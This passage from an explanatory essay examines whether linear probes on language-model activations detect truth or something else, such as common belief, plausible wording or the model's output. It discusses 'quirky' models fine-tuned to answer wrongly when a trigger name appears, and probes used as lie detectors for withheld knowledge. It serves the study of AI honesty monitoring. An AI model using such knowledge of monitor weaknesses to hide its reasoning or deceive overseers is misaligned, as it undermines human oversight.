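But methods fitted to the same statements aren't independent. Once logistic regression and the mass-mean method agree, a support vector machine will probably agree with them, whichever feature they have found. Suppose that each further agreement has a probability of 0.99 if the feature is truth and 0.985 if it is common belief. Nine further agreements then raise the probability that the feature is truth from 51.4% to only 52.6%.

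Agreement between language models has the same weakness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the activations for each question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on another model's. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, probes on ten models could all agree because they detect which questions are easy. Models trained on similar text may also learn the same misconceptions, so a direction for common belief could appear in all of them.

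### Statements that separate the explanations

Now suppose we test the probe on common misconceptions, such as "Bats are blind", and that the probability of it labelling them false is 0.80 if it has found a truth direction and 0.10 if it has found common belief. If it labels them false, the odds that it has found a truth direction rise by a factor of eight, and the probability goes from 51.4% to 89.4%. It would take about 36 independent agreements between methods to raise the odds as much. If it labels them true, the probability falls to 19.0%.

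The 0.80 may be below 1 because the language model learned the misconception. A probe that accurately reads what the model represents as true would then label "Bats are blind" as true. A failure on misconceptions is therefore hard to interpret without separate evidence that the model represents them as false. This makes the possibility that a probe tracks common belief rather than truth one of the hardest to rule out, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't rule it out.

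Other alternatives are easier to test. Garg's text classifiers measure how well wording alone predicts the labels, and expectation-inverted lying separates truth from following instructions. Farquhar and colleagues separated truth from a character's stated opinion and found that CCS often tracked the opinion.

### Probable text

To check whether truth probes only detect plausible wording, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens. They then ended each passage with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. No passage makes a factual claim whose truth depends on the ending. One is a blurb for a market report on sweaters, and another is a programmer's request for help. They trained probes to tell the two kinds of ending apart and tested these probes on true and false statements.

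These probes were accurate on Spanish–English translations, where true statements also tend to be probable text. They did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable text. The passages in these datasets look very different from short factual statements. That difference alone could explain poor accuracy, but not results consistently below chance. A probe for plausibility should also do worse than chance on these datasets, because it would tend to label true statements false.

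By contrast, the truth probes trained on city statements and their negations classified negated translations almost perfectly, so they can't have been detecting plausibility alone.

The negation control separates truth from plausible wording but not from common belief. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" ends with a probable word, but it is false and hardly anyone believes it.

The false statements in many datasets are also easy to recognise as false. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that such synthetic data are unrealistic and propose a way to sample more plausible true and false statements.

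### Models trained to answer wrongly

A probe might also detect what the model is about to output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors only when the prompt contains the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contains "Alice". They used eight models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning each one separately on 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

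Bob follows specific rules rather than simply reversing the correct answers. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

The probes learned only from prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output coincide. The training data therefore couldn't determine which of the two a probe would follow. On prompts with Bob they differ. Mallen and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

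$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from one trained to predict correct answers on Alice's prompts. A PGR of 0% means the probe predicts the correct answer no better than a probe for Bob's answers, and 100% means it does as well as a probe on a truthful model.

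In the last column of the table, the probes were also limited to the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

| Method | Alice to Bob | Alice, easy, to Bob, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
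| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on pair differences | 66% | 54% |

All seven methods favoured the correct answer over the model's output. This agreement is much more informative than agreement on Alice's prompts would be, because a probe that tracked the output would have scored near the minimum here.

The result depends on the layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance, on questions like those it was trained on, was at least 95% of its maximum. In later layers, logistic-regression probes sometimes matched Bob's answers instead. At least for the supervised methods, a probe's accuracy on Alice's prompts poorly predicted which answer it would match on Bob's.

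CCS and PCA rarely followed the output, but they did much worse when their training data included Bob's prompts. PGR on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and from 54% to 36% for PCA. So being able to train on unlabelled data, the main attraction of these methods, was no advantage here.

These experiments leave other explanations open. Mallen and colleagues considered a "chameleon" hypothesis, in which the activations represent either truth or a typical persona's views, and the model adjusts its output to suit the character in the prompt. A typical persona is usually right about arithmetic and well-known cities, so a probe for its views could also do well. Bob's errors also came from fine-tuning that changed the models only slightly and may have left their earlier knowledge intact. A model that learned a falsehood in its original training may have no correct answer for a probe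 to find.

Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model might never track truth and might instead use some other process that gives the right answer whenever people can check it. Probes trained on checkable questions would learn to detect that process, and nothing in their training would show that they weren't detecting truth.

In ordinary conversation, a probe's readings can track the model's output much more closely. *Not One Belief* (2026) applied a fixed probe to dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B and found that the probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept.

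### What the output already shows

When a probe identifies right answers better than a model's output does, researchers often infer that the model "knows more than it shows". This inference depends on how they read the output.

The earlier experiments by Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by the average log probability of its tokens. By that measure, the five models were only 35–48% accurate on four-option science questions, and the correctness direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (October 2026) found that activations mostly contain no more knowledge than the output shows.

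Agreement between methods doesn't show whether the baseline they are compared with is too weak. Armstrong and colleagues found that a logistic-regression probe trained on the same 50 questions came within 2.1 percentage points of the difference-of-means direction. Both methods would still look better than they are if the baseline understated how much can be learned from the output.

Other recent studies also find that the advantage depends on the baseline:

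- In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline with only ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat probes on answers that the model had written itself.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) predicted whether answers were correct from features of the prompt, such as how obscure the topic was. Adding activations improved accuracy by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise.
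- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) warns that leaving information out of the output baseline can increase the apparent gain from activations while making the final detector worse. Gains were more pronounced on multiple-choice questions.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* also describes a task in which the answer text alone doesn't reveal whether the answer is correct. The model is given an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position. A control given only the proposed position scored 0.500, which is chance level. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe scored 0.58 and the output 0.54. So activations can contain more information than the output shows, but the difference was clear only where the model could do part of the calculation.

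Gains on correctness may be limited because, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes, whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model need not represent it. The model does, however, compute its own decision to refuse. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, similarly conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. One class of false answers produced activations that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, so standard detectors missed them.

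However, a probe may be detecting truth rather than the model's output even if it adds no information about correctness beyond that output. If a model usually answers truthfully, a truth probe and an output probe will both predict correctness well, and neither will add much to the other. Distinguishing them requires cases like Bob's prompts, where the model answers wrongly despite having the right answer available.

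### Changing what counts as "not true"

Methods can also agree because they share a definition of truth. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested how much a probe depends on which statements are labeled true in its training data. They ran 16 models on statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, the data included claims about invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), claims from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and random vectors that resemble activations.

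The original probe separated true statements from everything else. Dies and colleagues then relabelled one of the other groups as true and retrained the probe on the same activations. The table shows how many true statements the retrained probe classified differently.

| Group relabelled as true | City locations | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
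| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random vectors | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

For word meanings, relabelling the invented names often made the new direction almost perpendicular to the old one. The retrained probe rejected 47% of the true statements that the original probe had accepted.

Dies and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of truth is brittle for unfamiliar content. But a direction should change when its target changes. In the earlier example, true, false and invented statements have average activations of $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1.73)$. If we leave out the invented statements, the mass-mean direction is horizontal. Counting them as not true turns it 30 degrees one way, and counting them as true turns it 30 degrees the other way. The model is the same in all three cases, and the three groups remain equally far apart.

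Dies and colleagues accept that a large rotation need not reduce accuracy. The changed verdicts are better evidence of a problem than the rotation, because in this example the average true statement stays on the "true" side under all three definitions. But the original probe accepted only about 70% of true statements about word meanings, compared with 94% of those about cities, so it was unreliable on word meanings from the start. A later version of the study, with 21 models, reports that retrained probes almost always rejected fewer than 10% of the true statements the original probes had accepted, so the 47% may be unusually high.

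One research team might count invented statements as not true, while another leaves them out. Each team could find that its own methods agree perfectly, even if the two teams' directions differ. Neither team would discover the difference by adding another method.

### When methods or datasets disagree

A low cosine is weak evidence that two probes detect different features, for much the same reason that agreement is weak evidence for truth. Ying and colleagues found cosines near zero even between probes that transferred almost perfectly, so a low cosine is likely whether or not two probes detect the same feature.

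Failed transfer can also be misleading, as with the general and polarity-sensitive directions discussed earlier. If those two directions are perpendicular and equally long, the mass-mean directions for affirmative and negated statements have a cosine of 0, and a probe trained on either group performs at chance on the other. Both results would suggest that the groups share no truth direction, even though the general direction separates true from false in both.

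Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions are roughly perpendicular, and eventually they align. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like close association and later a more abstract feature that matches truth in both datasets. An experimenter who looked only at the layers where the directions are perpendicular might conclude that no common direction exists, but a probe trained on both datasets could find one.

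The same caution applies to a result in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that probes for a model's errors generalise within a skill but not universally, which they take as a challenge to universal truthfulness features. The failures that Azizian and colleagues found after training on six tasks at once are stronger evidence against them, because joint training gives a shared direction a better chance to emerge.

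### Should a truth direction have to affect behaviour?

Some researchers want evidence that a model uses a direction before they accept that it represents truth. A probe can succeed by reading information that later layers don't use and that might be a by-product of some other computation. Mallen and colleagues would expect a representation of truth to help the model with its predictions or with some other task. They would also expect it to match human judgement in clear cases, be internally consistent, and stay the same when someone rewords a statement.

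They also cite earlier work arguing that predictors based on causes hold up better when conditions change. To test which directions influence the output, they reflected activations across the midpoint of each probe's direction,

$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,w,$$

where $w$ has length one and $\mu$ is the average activation. An activation that was on the "true" side ends up equally far on the "false" side. Difference-of-means directions had much more influence than the other supervised directions, and they also lost the least when the test questions were harder than the training questions. On the other hand, logistic regression recovered more of the gap between Alice and Bob, so the more influential direction wasn't always the better guide to truth.

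The argument against requiring a direction to control the output is that a monitor only needs to read truth, whether or not the model acts on it. On Bob's prompts, the activations contain the correct answer, but the model gives a different one. A direction that controlled the output there would track Bob's answers rather than the truth, so accepting only such directions would exclude the signal that a lie detector is meant to find. In the middle layers, where the probes followed truth best, reflecting the activations had relatively little effect on the output. Mallen and colleagues caution that this may only mean that errors from the altered activations build up over the remaining layers.

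A direction that affects the output isn't necessarily specific to truth either. In the steering experiments on Llama-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from the probable-text control made the model treat many false translations as true, although that direction was a poor truth probe overall.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. Researchers need causal evidence to say that a model uses a truth direction. If they want to read truth from activations, they need evidence that the readings stay accurate on new material.

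Causal tests also need controls that separate truth from its alternatives. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), which looks for knowledge that models withhold, changed a model's answer by steering it along a direction for recognising the right answer. Steering along a matched direction for the output did not change the answer. Marks and Tegmark measured their steering effects only on affirmative translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate the two, because pushing the model towards "probable" should make it more likely to label those statements "FALSE", while pushing it towards "true" should still make it answer "TRUE".
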